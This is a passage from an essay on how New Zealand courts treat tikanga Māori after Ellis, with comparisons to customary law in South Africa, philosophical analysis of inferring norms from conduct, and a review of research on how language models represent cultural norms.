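Lawyers who object to *Ellis* from the other side start with people like Ellis and the complainants, who were not Māori. Peter Watts KC, an emeritus professor, developed their argument most fully in the New Zealand Law Review (2025). According to LawFuel's *Tikanga, Ellis, and a Legal Earthquake*, Watts thinks the Supreme Court made tikanga potentially relevant to every question of common law or statutory interpretation, in a case whose facts had no connection with it. Statutes dating back to 1841 made English common law the foundation of New Zealand's legal system, and he argues that only Parliament or a referendum could change that. He also argues that the decision leaves lawyers, businesses and citizens unsure who defines tikanga and how much it varies from place to place.

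The blogger ajpenk, in *Is the Supreme Court’s decision on tikanga an outlier or a harbinger?*, asks whom the people who define tikanga represent and who can hold them to account. The majority judges said courts should not develop the content of tikanga, but they also made it relevant to everyone. A person who lives by the common law can at least read past judgments to find out what it requires.

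New Zealand courts used to deal with this problem by testing a custom before they recognised it. The test came from *Public Trustee v Loasby* (1908), a case about the customs for a chief's tangihanga, or funeral. The judge asked whether the custom existed as a matter of fact, whether it was contrary to any statute, and whether it was reasonable in the circumstances. Roberts explains that the Court of Appeal took a stricter version, which also required a custom to be ancient and certain, from an English legal encyclopedia in *Takamore* in 2011. Critics of *Ellis* often attribute those extra conditions to *Loasby* itself.

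The rāhui that followed the Whakaari eruption shows how much difference the added conditions make. No court applied either test to it, so the last column is a rough estimate.

| Condition | 1908 test | 2011 version | Would the Whakaari rāhui meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists as a fact | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| No statute stands in the way | Yes | Yes | Probably, while people follow it voluntarily |
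| Reasonable | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Has existed since time immemorial | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Has continued without interruption | No | Yes | Hard to prove |
| Certain in its terms, area and the people it binds | No | Yes | Doubtful |

In English law, "time immemorial" traditionally means before 1189, which is probably before anyone lived in New Zealand. A court could read the condition more generously, but continuity would still be a problem, because colonisation interrupted many Māori practices. The Crown could then benefit from an interruption it had helped to cause. Certainty would also be hard to show for the Whakaari rāhui, since the iwi changed its terms while it was in force and never had to settle whether it bound people who were not Māori.

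In *Ellis*, the three majority judges said that courts should no longer apply these tests. Glazebrook called them colonial relics, and thought that requiring certainty and consistency went against the nature of tikanga. Courts now consider tikanga where it is relevant, unless a statute or binding precedent prevents them from doing so, and decide its weight case by case rather than by a new test. The condition about statutes has more or less survived, but a litigant can predict much less about how a court will otherwise treat tikanga.

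Watts's point about the missing connection seems weaker. ABlawg (2022), a Canadian legal blog, reports that Glazebrook considered tikanga even though nobody involved was Māori because the rule about appeals by the dead would apply to everyone in New Zealand, including Māori, and so had to suit them too. Older cases also seem to count against Watts's point. Down and Williams (2022), in *Building the Foundations of Tikanga Jurisprudence*, note that Pākehā benefited when the court applied Māori custom in *Loasby* and again in a 1910 whaling case.

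How strongly the certainty objection applies to AI depends on what a system does with tikanga. A visitor who asks a chatbot how to behave at a pōwhiri can ignore its advice. But suppose a council used an AI system to screen applications to build near a burial ground, and the system rejected one because of a tikanga that the applicant could not find written down anywhere. The applicant would have a fair complaint, even if the system was right about the tikanga. The council would owe them an explanation, the name of someone who could confirm the tikanga, and a way to challenge the decision.

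### What Parliament and the courts have done since

Watts wants Parliament either to restore the *Loasby* test or to write a clear framework for tikanga. It has done neither. In April 2025 it voted 112 to 11 against the Treaty Principles Bill, which would have defined the treaty's principles in legislation. The bill came from ACT, a governing coalition party that returned to the subject before the 2026 election.

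In *One Law for All with One Future Together*, ACT leader Seymour proposes to stop tikanga influencing court decisions except where Parliament has expressly allowed it. Te Ao Māori News' *ACT’s One Law for All policy an attempt to re-litigate Treaty Principles* (2026) describes a softer version, in which courts could also use tikanga where it was directly relevant, such as in a dispute between iwi. Under Seymour's wording, a judge might have to settle such a dispute without considering the norms that both iwi recognised. The legal scholar Carwyn Jones replied that Parliament is already supreme and can overrule any decision it dislikes.

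ACT may not get the votes. The coalition won 65 of the 130 seats in November, including 13 for ACT (MacManus, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, 2026). The prime minister will need the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

Parliament has been willing to overrule the courts on narrower questions. Mike Smith, a Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Kahu elder, sued large companies over their greenhouse gas emissions, relying partly on tikanga, and in 2024 the Supreme Court let his claim go to trial. Tukaki (2026) reports in *Climate Courts Shut Down* that Parliament has since passed a law blocking claims of this kind. The law is about emissions, so it does not affect *Ellis*.

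Meanwhile, the courts have continued to consider tikanga. Roberts found that lower courts had readily adopted *Ellis*, although its remarks on method may not bind them. In August 2026 the Supreme Court heard another case brought by Smith, this time against the Crown. Te Hunga Rōia Māori o Aotearoa (2026), the Māori Law Society, made submissions on how far tikanga creates common law obligations for the Crown. The Society reads *Ellis* as treating tikanga as a direct source of enforceable rights, whereas the High Court had said in 2022 that the Crown need not follow tikanga "in and of itself". Critics are therefore right that the law remains unsettled, although judges often take years to settle new common law case by case.

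### How the Land Court remade land custom

The Native Land Court produced the kind of certainty that critics of *Ellis* find lacking. Its rule about owners absent for three generations was one example. Under the Native Lands Act 1865, it also usually named no more than ten people on the title to a block of land, even though hundreds might have had rights in it. Those named became the legal owners and could sell the land, while the others kept rights in tikanga that they could not enforce.

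The court also changed how land was inherited. In the Papakura case of 1867, its chief judge, Francis Fenton, decided that a dead owner's children should inherit in equal shares. The court came to apply this rule whether or not each child still used the land, although in tikanga a child's claim depended partly on keeping up a connection with it. Over the generations, titles passed to more people, many of whom lived far away, and their shares became smaller.

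The three-generation rule shut out absent people who had kept up their ties, while the inheritance rule gave full shares to absent people who had not. In both cases the court replaced a judgement about relationships with a fact an official could check. An AI developer would be tempted to do the same, because a date of departure is much easier to record in a database than a relationship.

Historians know about these changes mainly from the court's minute books, which record what witnesses said and what judges ordered, and from later inquiries by the Waitangi Tribunal. The minute books are very good evidence of the court's rules but weaker evidence of earlier custom, because the witnesses were trying to win land and would have learned which arguments worked.

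### Official and living custom in South Africa

Colonial governments in Africa went further and wrote whole codes. Officials in Natal, now part of South Africa, produced a code of African customary law in 1878, and the colony made it binding in 1891. The code treated most women as minors for life and made the male head of a family the owner of its property. The ownership rule remained in force in KwaZulu-Natal until 2008, when the Constitutional Court struck it down after a challenge by Elizabeth Gumede, whose husband was divorcing her.

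These officials drew on what local people told them. In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), the historian Martin Chanock used colonial records from what are now Malawi and Zambia to study how customary law took shape there. He argued that chiefs and older men described custom to officials in ways that strengthened their control over women and younger men, at a time when paid work in towns and mines was weakening it. The officials had therefore consulted only the part of the community with most to gain from a strict answer. Few written records exist of what people did before colonisation, so Chanock's evidence shows how the official version formed better than it shows what came before.

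South African judges now distinguish official customary law, which appears in codes, textbooks and old judgments, from living customary law, which people follow. The difference mattered in *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004). When two young girls' father died, his property went to their grandfather under the official rule that only male relatives could inherit, and he planned to sell their home to pay for the funeral. In the past, a male heir also took on a duty to support the dead man's family. As families changed, heirs often stopped fulfilling that duty, but magistrates kept applying the rule about property.

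The Constitutional Court found that the official version poorly reflected true customary law and that many communities had adapted their practice. But the adaptations were not uniform, and partly because of this uncertainty, the majority did not think it could build a new rule from living custom. It ruled for the girls by striking the old rule down as unfair discrimination, and applied the general law of inheritance until Parliament could act. Justice Ngcobo, dissenting, would have kept the custom and developed it so that women could inherit.

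In *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), the same court let living custom prevail. The Valoyi, a community in Limpopo province, had passed over a chief's daughter in 1968 because she was a woman. In the 1990s its traditional authorities decided that she should become chief, and a male cousin later challenged the decision. Lower courts sided with him because past practice clearly supported his claim. They relied on a 1921 test that required a custom to be certain, reasonable and long observed by everyone, much like the stricter New Zealand test. The Constitutional Court held that the test did not suit customary law, because a community that had to prove long and uniform practice could never change its customs. But it told judges to weigh certainty and the protection of rights against a community's need to develop its law.

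This history supports much of what Sykes and Jackson feared, because outsiders' versions of custom did real damage and lasted for generations. But it also shows that a clear rule can be wrong, since the official rule in *Bhe* was clear but no longer matched how many families lived. A model that learns a people's customs from published text will probably learn the official version too. Unlike a colonial code, the model can be corrected within months, but only if its developers listen to someone who knows that it is wrong.

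### What staying out leaves in place

The experts in *Ellis* shared many of these fears and recorded them for the Court, but still supported making tikanga a source of the common law. Roberts reports that they believed the law should develop from both legal traditions. Their decision carries weight because they knew the dangers and had nothing to gain from Ellis's appeal. It doesn't show that most experts would agree, since people who reject the project are less likely to attend a wānanga that lawyers have convened to assist a court. The experts also didn't endorse AI. Judges must publish their reasons and their rulings can be appealed, but few chatbots operate under comparable conditions.

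Courts that ignore tikanga still have to decide cases by some norm. In *Takamore*, that norm was the executor's right to choose the burial place, which English courts had established in the nineteenth century. In *Interlegality, interdependence and independence*, a paper for the Law Commission, Roughan (2023) argues that when the state treats its own law as the only law, that law becomes "law for some and force for others". She proposes shared institutions in which Māori and the state would jointly decide how their two legal systems relate. People who worry about certainty could get answers there, but they would have to accept that Parliament is not the only body that decides what counts as law. Sykes might also be unsatisfied, since Māori would share the power to define with the state.

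Similarly, leaving tikanga out of an AI model does not make it neutral. If a hospital asks the model to draft a letter about a dead patient's belongings, the letter will follow whatever customs are most common in the model's training text. For most models, those are unlikely to be Māori.

Critics like Sykes could answer that outsiders can hand the decision over instead of applying tikanga or ignoring it. Roberts cites the lawyer Natalie Coates, who argues that courts should recognise when a matter belongs with Māori institutions and defer to them. A model could do the same by telling the hospital that a decision belongs to the family and declining to suggest an answer. That would avoid most of the distortion Sykes fears and would not bind anyone to norms they could not read.

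Handing over decisions will not cover everything, because software also contains norms that nobody thinks of as decisions. Many hospital forms have a single space for "next of kin", which assumes that one person can speak for the patient. A whānau might expect several people to speak, or to choose a speaker after meeting. A hospital AI system that fills in this form will enter one name unless somebody who knows what the whānau would expect has changed the form.

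## Whether conduct alone shows what the norm is

To correct a hospital form, someone first has to find out what a whānau would expect it to say. The least intrusive way is to look at what whānau have done before. People who think a machine can learn tikanga by watching expect a long enough record to show what whānau would expect. People who want the machine to ask think the record will always be incomplete. Two marae that broke their own kawa are a good test of these views.

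### What a watcher would make of the two marae

The Law Commission tells the stories side by side, without naming either hapū, as examples of what is tika prevailing over strict procedure. In Temara's story, the hosts let the travelling elders take their dead companion home after the three-day limit had passed. In Metge's story, the hosts let a family with only female speakers claim a dead man, although only men could speak there.

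In Metge's story, each side gave way to the other, and the family chose to leave the dead man with his hosts. A record of who came to each marae and where each body was buried would show that people came for a body and went home without it, as they would after a refusal. An observer keeping that record would probably conclude that the hosts had won a dispute.

Temara's story is easier to express in numbers. Suppose a watcher initially thinks four hypotheses about the three-day rule are equally likely, then sees the hosts keep the rule in 20 ordinary cases and release one body to the travelling elders. The percentages in the first two columns are illustrative.

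| Hypothesis | Chance of keeping the rule in an ordinary case | Chance of this release | Probability after 20 ordinary cases | Probability after the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is absolute | 98% | 2% | 31% | 1.4% |
| People keep it loosely | 90% | 10% | 6% | 1.3% |
| It yields when keeping it would wrong a relationship | 98% | 70% | 31% | 49% |
| It yields to senior visitors | 98% | 70% | 31% | 49% |

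To get the last column, the watcher multiplies the chances of everything that happened under each hypothesis. For the absolute rule, the product is 0.98²⁰ × 0.02, or about 0.013. For each of the two rules with exceptions, it is 0.98²⁰ × 0.70, or about 0.47. The watcher then rescales the four results to add up to one, which gives the probabilities.

Two of the four hypotheses are now very unlikely, and nearly all of what the watcher learned came from the single release. After twenty ordinary burials, the absolute rule was still as likely as either rule with an exception, so a learner that discarded the release as noise would have lost the most useful event in its data.

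But the last two hypotheses are tied, and another 2,000 ordinary burials would not separate them, because both predict the same outcome every time. The watcher needs a case where their predictions differ. If a dead man's teenage niece came alone to ask for him, the hosts might be 35 times as likely to agree under the relationship hypothesis as under the seniority hypothesis (70% against 2%). In this example, though, only one case in 21 involved any exception, and the watcher could wait many years for the right one. Meanwhile, a system that had settled on seniority would advise the niece not to ask.

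The watcher might look to Metge's story for more evidence. Those hosts also gave way for the sake of a bereaved family, and the visitors' seniority plays no part in the story. This would support the relationship hypothesis if the two marae, which have different rules, recognise the same kind of exception. Somebody who already knows how much tikanga values generosity to the bereaved could reasonably assume that they do, but this is most of what the watcher was trying to find out. The Commission chose both stories because the hosts relented, so they show that kawa can yield but provide little evidence of how often it does.

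The people on the marae had better evidence, because they heard the travellers speak of their sorrow and shame. Suppose a watcher who could follow the speeches thought there was a 60% chance of hearing this if the rule yields to relationships, and a 10% chance under each of the other hypotheses. Hearing the speeches would then raise the watcher's probability that the rule yields to relationships from 49% to about 85%.

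A lot depends on whether speech counts as conduct. A camera that tracks bodies and burials cannot tell the last two hypotheses apart, but a language model that understands spoken Māori might. Those who think machines can learn by watching should surely include speech. But a learner that relies on what people say about their reasons is already partway to asking them. As with asking, hosts may also give a gracious reason in public and have another in mind.

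### Many rules fit the same conduct

The watcher's difficulty is a mild case of an old puzzle in philosophy. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein described the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action fits the rule under some interpretation. Saul Kripke sharpened the paradox in 1982 with an example from arithmetic, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains.

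Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Everyone assumes that by "plus" they mean addition. But they might have meant "quus", which Kripke defined like this:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both rules. For the new sum 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5, and the person's past answers do not favour either one. The three-day rule has similar alternatives. For example, "Bury after three days unless the visitors ask for the dead man's fingernails" also fits Temara's story.

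Kripke's sceptic argues for a much more radical conclusion than the watcher needs. Miller, in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, notes that all sides agree that this conclusion is about which facts exist, not merely what anyone can know. The sceptic grants people perfect memory and full access to their own minds, but still denies that anything in their minds makes it true that they meant addition.

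If the sceptic is right, asking the hosts is no better than watching them, since nothing in their past settles which rule they were following. Writing the rule down doesn't help either, because its words are open to the same doubt. The sceptical argument therefore gives no reason to prefer one way of specifying tikanga over another. To justify asking, it is enough that hosts usually know what they are doing and that a watcher with a record of their past conduct may not.

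Kripke considered the reply that addition is simpler than quaddition. He rejected it because simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact about which is right, and the sceptic denies that there is. That objection doesn't affect the watcher, who assumes that the hosts are following some rule and wants to know which. A Bayesian learner can set aside the fingernail rule and thousands like it by giving simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability.

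Simplicity is less useful for choosing between the two tied hypotheses. "It yields to senior visitors" is short, and a watcher can estimate people's ages by looking at them. "It yields when keeping it would wrong a relationship" needs a lot of explaining to an outsider. If the learner therefore starts out thinking the seniority rule three times as likely, it ends up 73% confident in that rule and 24% confident in the relationship rule. A learner that already had the concept of whanaungatanga would find the relationship rule just as short. So simplicity depends on which concepts the learner starts with, and someone can supply those concepts in writing. Similarly, Oldenburg and Tan propose using language models to set a norm learner's starting probabilities.

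Another reply to Kripke identifies what people mean with what they are disposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates a difficulty with this view using a woman who always forgets to carry, and so says that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions determine the rule she is following, 28 is the right answer for her. A norm learner that equates the norm with what people regularly do will likewise treat lapses as correct in any community that often falls short of its own standards.

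The encyclopedia also covers George Wilson's reading of Kripke. Wilson thinks that what people mean by an expression is settled only over time. Something like this may be true of the three-day rule. Perhaps nobody on that marae had ever considered elders who came back late and asked for so little. In that case the earlier burials did not contain the answer, and an expert asked the week before might not have known it either. The hosts worked it out when they heard the travellers speak.

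Wittgenstein's response to the paradox gives some support to people who favour learning norms by watching. He thought there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp when they obey the rule or go against it in actual cases. In his view, adding more written explanations would never be enough. But people who learn a practice this way take part in it, and others correct them when they go wrong. A machine that only watches gets much less of this participation and correction.

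### A habit and a rule can look alike

So far the watcher has known that some rule about burial exists, but often even that is unclear. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how a rule differs from a habit. If most of a group goes to the cinema on Saturday nights, that is a habit, and nobody who stays at home has done anything wrong. If the group has a rule that men take off their hats in church, members consider a man who keeps his hat on to be at fault and accept his lapse as a good reason to criticise him. At least some of them also see taking off one's hat as a standard for everyone.

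Hart called this attitude the internal aspect of rules. It doesn't have to involve any special feeling, since people can accept a rule without feeling compelled. An observer could record that chess players all move the queen in the same way, but players who share this attitude also have views about how everyone ought to move it.

Stephens (2001), in *Mäori Law and Hart*, finds the same attitude in tikanga. People say that an action "is tikanga" or is not, and judge ceremonies by that standard. They also use the word fluidly, for both the underlying values and the practices that follow from them. Stephens grants that this usage may look like uncertainty from outside, but argues that those who see it from the inside find no fatal uncertainty in it.

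Supporters of norm inference have a good answer to Hart in his own point that the internal attitude has outward signs. People criticise one another, demand that others conform, and admit that such criticism is fair, and an observer can record all of this. The participants in Tan and Ong's experiment relied on one such sign, a bystander's objection. The travellers in Temara's story gave an even clearer sign when they asked for a dead friend's fingernails. People don't make that request if they think their hosts barely care about the rule, so the request alone would almost have ruled out the hypothesis that people kept the rule loosely.

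These signs are much better at showing that a rule exists than at showing what it is. Tan and Ong gave participants the wording of a norm and asked how likely it was to exist, so participants never had to work out its content. Temara's story mentions no objection to the release, which would be equally consistent with an exception for relationships and an exception for elders.

People can also criticise conduct that breaks no rule. Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, discusses an example used by Hart's critics, in which people generally stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road. They have good reason to, and might well tell off someone who didn't, but they are not following a rule. Similarly, a person on a beach who shouts at a swimmer may be worried about a current or a rāhui. Someone watching who can't hear the words will have trouble telling which.

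The absence of criticism can mislead too. Stephens retells an incident that the writer J. Polack recorded in the 1830s, when Europeans kept breaking a tapu on the Whanganui River. A chief fired muskets at their boats as they passed. A meeting then agreed unanimously that people should no longer shoot at Europeans over such things. An observer who arrived a month later would have seen Europeans break the tapu without consequences, and would have become less confident that the tapu existed. But the meeting had decided how to treat Europeans who broke the tapu, which is not the same as lifting it. Polack was a condescending witness, and the meeting may not have shared his view that the breaches were "trifles". Still, anyone who had been at the meeting would have known what it decided.

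Adams argues that Hart was describing what it is for a group to accept a rule, and that conduct is evidence of this acceptance rather than what the rule consists of. Many scholars read Hart differently, and late in life Hart more or less accepted their reading. Adams's reading seems more useful here because it allows a group to accept a rule that its members often break, just as a vegetarian who sometimes eats meat is still a vegetarian if they regard doing so as a lapse. Tikanga does need some practice to stay in force, but a learner that counts breaches without considering how people regard them can't tell whether people have abandoned a norm or still accept it and often break it.

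Hart also used the distinction to explain succession. He imagined a king, Rex, whose subjects obey him out of habit. When Rex dies, nobody has yet obeyed his son, so habit can't explain why the son's first order is already law. People must have accepted a rule about who succeeds. In Metge's story, the old men who held the speaking rights were the ones who noticed the problem with the visitors. A machine that only watched might learn that those men have a say in such matters, but it would not learn who has the right to decide after they die. It might treat their successors' first decision as a breach.

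Watching still has some use. Oldenburg and Tan think learners may do best to treat some norms, such as rituals, as skills and others as abstract rules that people can state and argue about. A machine could probably learn the usual order of a pōwhiri from enough recordings at the same marae. Knowing when the hosts should depart from that order is a different kind of knowledge, and it is the subject of both marae stories.

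### What a norm learner would have to be told

Oldenburg and Tan's learner sees everything and assumes that everyone follows the same norms. A learner on a real marae cannot see everything or rely on that assumption, and a longer record of the same kind would not fix either problem.

Decisions under tikanga often depend on relationships that an observer cannot see. Suppose ten groups ask a marae to release a body and the hosts agree to five of the requests. An observer might conclude that the hosts decide more or less at random. But if the five successful groups were all close kin of the dead person and the others were not, kinship would explain every decision. Stephens gives a traditional example in which the hidden fact is something a person said. An adopted child's claim to inherit could be against tikanga if the dead person had ruled it out in an ōhākī, or oral will. People made an ōhākī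 in front of their near relatives, so an outsider would have seen some adopted children inherit and others not, for no apparent reason.

Relationships also limit how far a norm extends. The Law Commission says that whakapapa and whanaungatanga can take in new groups of people. It also says that applying tikanga concepts in new settings can strain their meaning, and that whakapapa provides one boundary. Examples of generosity between related hapū don't show a learner whether workmates owe one another the same generosity.

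Filling this gap would require describing, for each recorded event, how the people were related, what they already owed one another and what the dead had asked for. Only the families could provide this information. They might reasonably refuse to hand over a genealogy, but a short note such as "close kin through his mother" would often be enough.

Restricted knowledge creates a different kind of gap in what a learner can observe. Karakia can place something under tapu, reduce the tapu or make the thing noa, and some are themselves tapu, so outsiders may never hear them. A learner might observe people avoiding a stretch of river for nine days and then returning. If it missed the karakia that lifted the restriction, it might infer that such restrictions last nine days. Observing ten more rivers would not help if the karakia were missing from every record. The learner needs the people responsible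 to tell it that the state of the place has changed, when it changed and whom to consult next time, but they don't need to disclose the words of the karakia. They could also mark where they have left something out, so that the learner doesn't invent an explanation.

Norm learners are built on the assumption that people who hold a norm can mostly follow it, which is a problem where colonisation has stopped people from doing so. After their learner did not confidently infer an obligation that the farmers found hard to meet, Oldenburg and Tan concluded that a better learner should distinguish failing to meet an obligation from not having one.

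Inferring a duty from conduct can go badly wrong if the watcher ignores whether people were able to act. Suppose a watcher wants to know whether families in a hapū have a duty to bring their dead home, and starts with even odds. It assumes that 90% of families would do so if they had the duty and 20% would if they did not. If it sees three families out of ten bring their dead home, it puts the odds against the duty at about 23,000 to 1. But suppose the other seven families could not do so, because they had lost their burial land or could not afford the journey. Their cases are then not evidence either way. All three families who could bring their dead home did, so the odds become about 91 to 1 in favour of the duty.

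An observer can also make the opposite error and infer a prohibition that does not exist. Oldenburg and Tan call a prohibition "accidentally fulfilled" when people never do what it would forbid, but for reasons unrelated to any norm. If a fence or a fishing regulation has kept a hapū away from a shellfish bed for fifty years, an observer could easily conclude that their tikanga forbids gathering there.

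To work out what people were able to do, a learner would need the date of each event, the laws in force at the time, who controlled the land and what the action would have cost. It would also need to know whether people regretted what they had not done. A family that apologises every year for a grave in the wrong place shows that the duty still holds. Older people's memories and historical records could supply some of this. Stephens warns, however, that the early Western writers put their own interpretations on Māori practice, and that the customs have changed a great deal since.

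Variation between hapū may seem the easiest gap to close, because statisticians have a standard tool for it. A hierarchical model estimates what all the groups have in common and how each one differs, relying more on the other groups when one has little data of its own. This suits the division between shared principles and local practice quite well. If a researcher recorded 21 burials at each of 700 marae, there would be 14,700 cases, which seems like a large sample.

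But if exceptions were as rare as in the worked example, each marae would contribute only one exception. The model's estimate of when a particular marae sets its kawa aside would then come mostly from other marae. Relying on other marae may be reasonable for something as widely shared as respect for the dead, but it would be a poor way to find out whether this marae has a three-day limit. Each record would need to include the marae, the hapū, the year and who had confirmed what the kawa was, since people from the same hapū can disagree about that too. Records of the rare exceptions would also need to include the hosts' reasons, in their own words if they were willing to give them.

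## What current AI models know about unwritten norms

Language models have learned about norms mostly from text, not from records of what particular hosts decided and why. People write down only some of what they know about how to behave, and have little reason to describe what everyone around them takes for granted. So a model might have learned much more about a norm that people argue about in print than about one they simply follow.

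### A comparison across 90 societies

The most thorough evidence comes from *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). The researchers used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as eating, singing or kissing, would be in each of ten situations. Ratings for the 150 scenarios ranged from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average rating for every scenario in every society.

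The models did well within any one society. Their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match, so they mostly predicted which scenarios people there found more acceptable than others. But a model could do well on this just by reflecting norms that hold nearly everywhere, such as laughing being more acceptable at a party than at a funeral.

The researchers tested whether the models knew how societies differ by comparing the estimates across societies for each scenario. They measured whether the differences were the right size and, separately, whether the right societies came out as stricter or more relaxed. An invented example with three societies shows why both measures are needed.

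| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Size of differences (1 = correct) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | +1 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Model 3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Model 1 puts the societies in the right order but makes them too similar. Model 2 gets the size of the differences between them right but reverses the order. Model 3 makes the societies too similar and also reverses their order, and its scores are close to those of the best real model.

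| Model | Size of differences between societies | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models therefore estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and their estimates for individual societies correlated only weakly with the survey results. Some of the mismatch comes from noise in the survey and in the models' answers, but correcting for it raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The survey relied on convenience samples, in which 70% of participants were students on average. That probably matters less than it seems, because the students' averages were almost identical to those of all participants, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students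 barely improved its estimates.

If models handle tikanga the way they handle countries, they will correctly state the shared principle that the dead are tapu but be unreliable about which marae has a three-day limit. The study can't show this directly because it gives New Zealand a single average, which doesn't distinguish between hapū, or even between Māori and other New Zealanders. I suspect models do worse on hapū than on countries, since far more has been published comparing countries.

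### Norms that people talk about

The models' knowledge also varied by behaviour. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

Survey participants also said why someone might disapprove of each behaviour. The more often they chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", the better the models identified which societies accepted the behaviour. This held after the researchers controlled for how much societies differed. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity, which would give models more to learn from. They call this explanation provisional because they studied only 15 behaviours and didn't measure how much text there is on each one.

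If they are right, a model should be much more accurate about the tikanga that guidebooks explain to visitors than about when a speech has gone on too long. A visitor could then form a good impression of the model while the hosts form a poor one.

Models also seem to estimate changes in norms poorly. For 26 of the societies, the researchers had an earlier survey from about twenty years before, and they asked each model to estimate ratings for both periods. After they excluded scenarios about listening to music on headphones, where the change is well known, three of the four models' estimates of change had almost no positive correlation with the measured change. The correlation for the fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.35. A model that estimates change this poorly might well describe an old form of a rāhui as the current one.

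### Asking in the local language

Models may know more about norms than their answers to English questions show. Eriksson and colleagues tested this for 16 societies by giving the models 30 of the scenarios in the language of the local survey. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimated differences between societies grew, though every model still underestimated them.

Some of that growth in variation was spurious. When the researchers asked about four societies in each of their four languages, the extra variation matched real differences better in two models but not in the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were especially easy to compare because both had used the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model recovered the differences between them, in Arabic or in English. Hapū similarly share te reo Māori, despite differences of dialect, so asking a question in te reo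 does not indicate whose tikanga it is about.

AI models are becoming more fluent in te reo Māori. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft project that adapted small open models to Māori and tested them on 12 benchmarks of language, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Average score in Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Māori model | 12 | 52.3% |
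| Gemma 3 | 27 | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 42.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 33.7% |

On a general-knowledge test that professional translators translated into Māori for the project, the larger Gemma model scored slightly higher, at 54.6% to 52.5%. None of these tests measures knowledge of what is tika. Most of them were first written in English, and machines translated the majority. Much of the training text also came from English. In the first stage of training, only a third of the text was Māori from the web. Another third was English that a machine had translated into Māori, and the rest was English. A model trained this way could produce good Māori and still reason from the assumptions of the English-language web.

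Even within language, a model that is good at one task may be bad at another. tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?*, a trade-press report on the M-GATE benchmark, covers Fijian, a distant relative of Māori. GPT-5.5 was the benchmark's best translator overall but did worse than random guessing on Fijian grammar. *LIBRA* (2025) tested models on bias and on local words from New Zealand text, but the best text generator it tested was Llama 3, which is now old.

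### Māori patients in a health test

No test of tikanga itself seems to have been published. The nearest is *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026), a health benchmark that includes Māori among six cultures. A model extracted its norms from written health profiles that cultural experts had compiled with communities. The 19 Māori norms include keeping food apart from tapu things such as medication, asking before discussing or touching the head, and wanting body tissue returned.

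They then invented ten patients for each culture. They chose at random whether each patient held each of the culture's values, and these values determined which norms the patient followed or avoided. A model was given 18 past conversations that hinted at these preferences without naming the patient's background, and then answered health questions taken from real forums. GPT-5.2 marked each answer against a checklist for that patient. GPT-5.2 was also tested, and its results, averaged over all six cultures, were typical of the better models.

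| What GPT-5.2 had to go on | Accommodated norms the patient followed | Respected the patient's avoidance of norms |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Past conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Past conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The patient's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a model that knew nothing about the patient scored 47%. It could respect a patient's wish to avoid a norm by never mentioning it. Models scored highest overall with Māori patients, but much of that came from norms those patients wanted to avoid. The researchers think the distinctive Māori words in the conversations made the cues easier to notice.

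There are also reasons to doubt the low scores. The average Māori patient followed or avoided nine norms, and a sensible answer about a rash might not have room for all nine. GPT-5.2 wrote the patients' conversations and the checklists, and it marked its own answers as well as its competitors'. On a sample of 50 answers, two human markers agreed with each other 74% of the time but with GPT-5.2 only 64% and 62% of the time.

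The test has deeper problems as a measure of tikanga. Some of its norms are generalisations about patients, such as distrusting the health system because of past discrimination. Nobody would be at fault for trusting their doctor, so in Hart's terms this distrust is closer to a habit than a rule. The random draw also produces patients who hold to mana but not to whanaungatanga, as if the concepts were independent. Finally, the patient's preference determines the right answer, whereas under tikanga relatives may have a claim that the patient would rather ignore.

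### What Hawaiian teachers found

A checklist test can miss problems that people notice when they try to use a model for their own work. In *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15 educators at Hawaiian public schools with language immersion programmes and interviewed four. Hawaiian and Māori are closely related Polynesian languages, and colonisation suppressed both.

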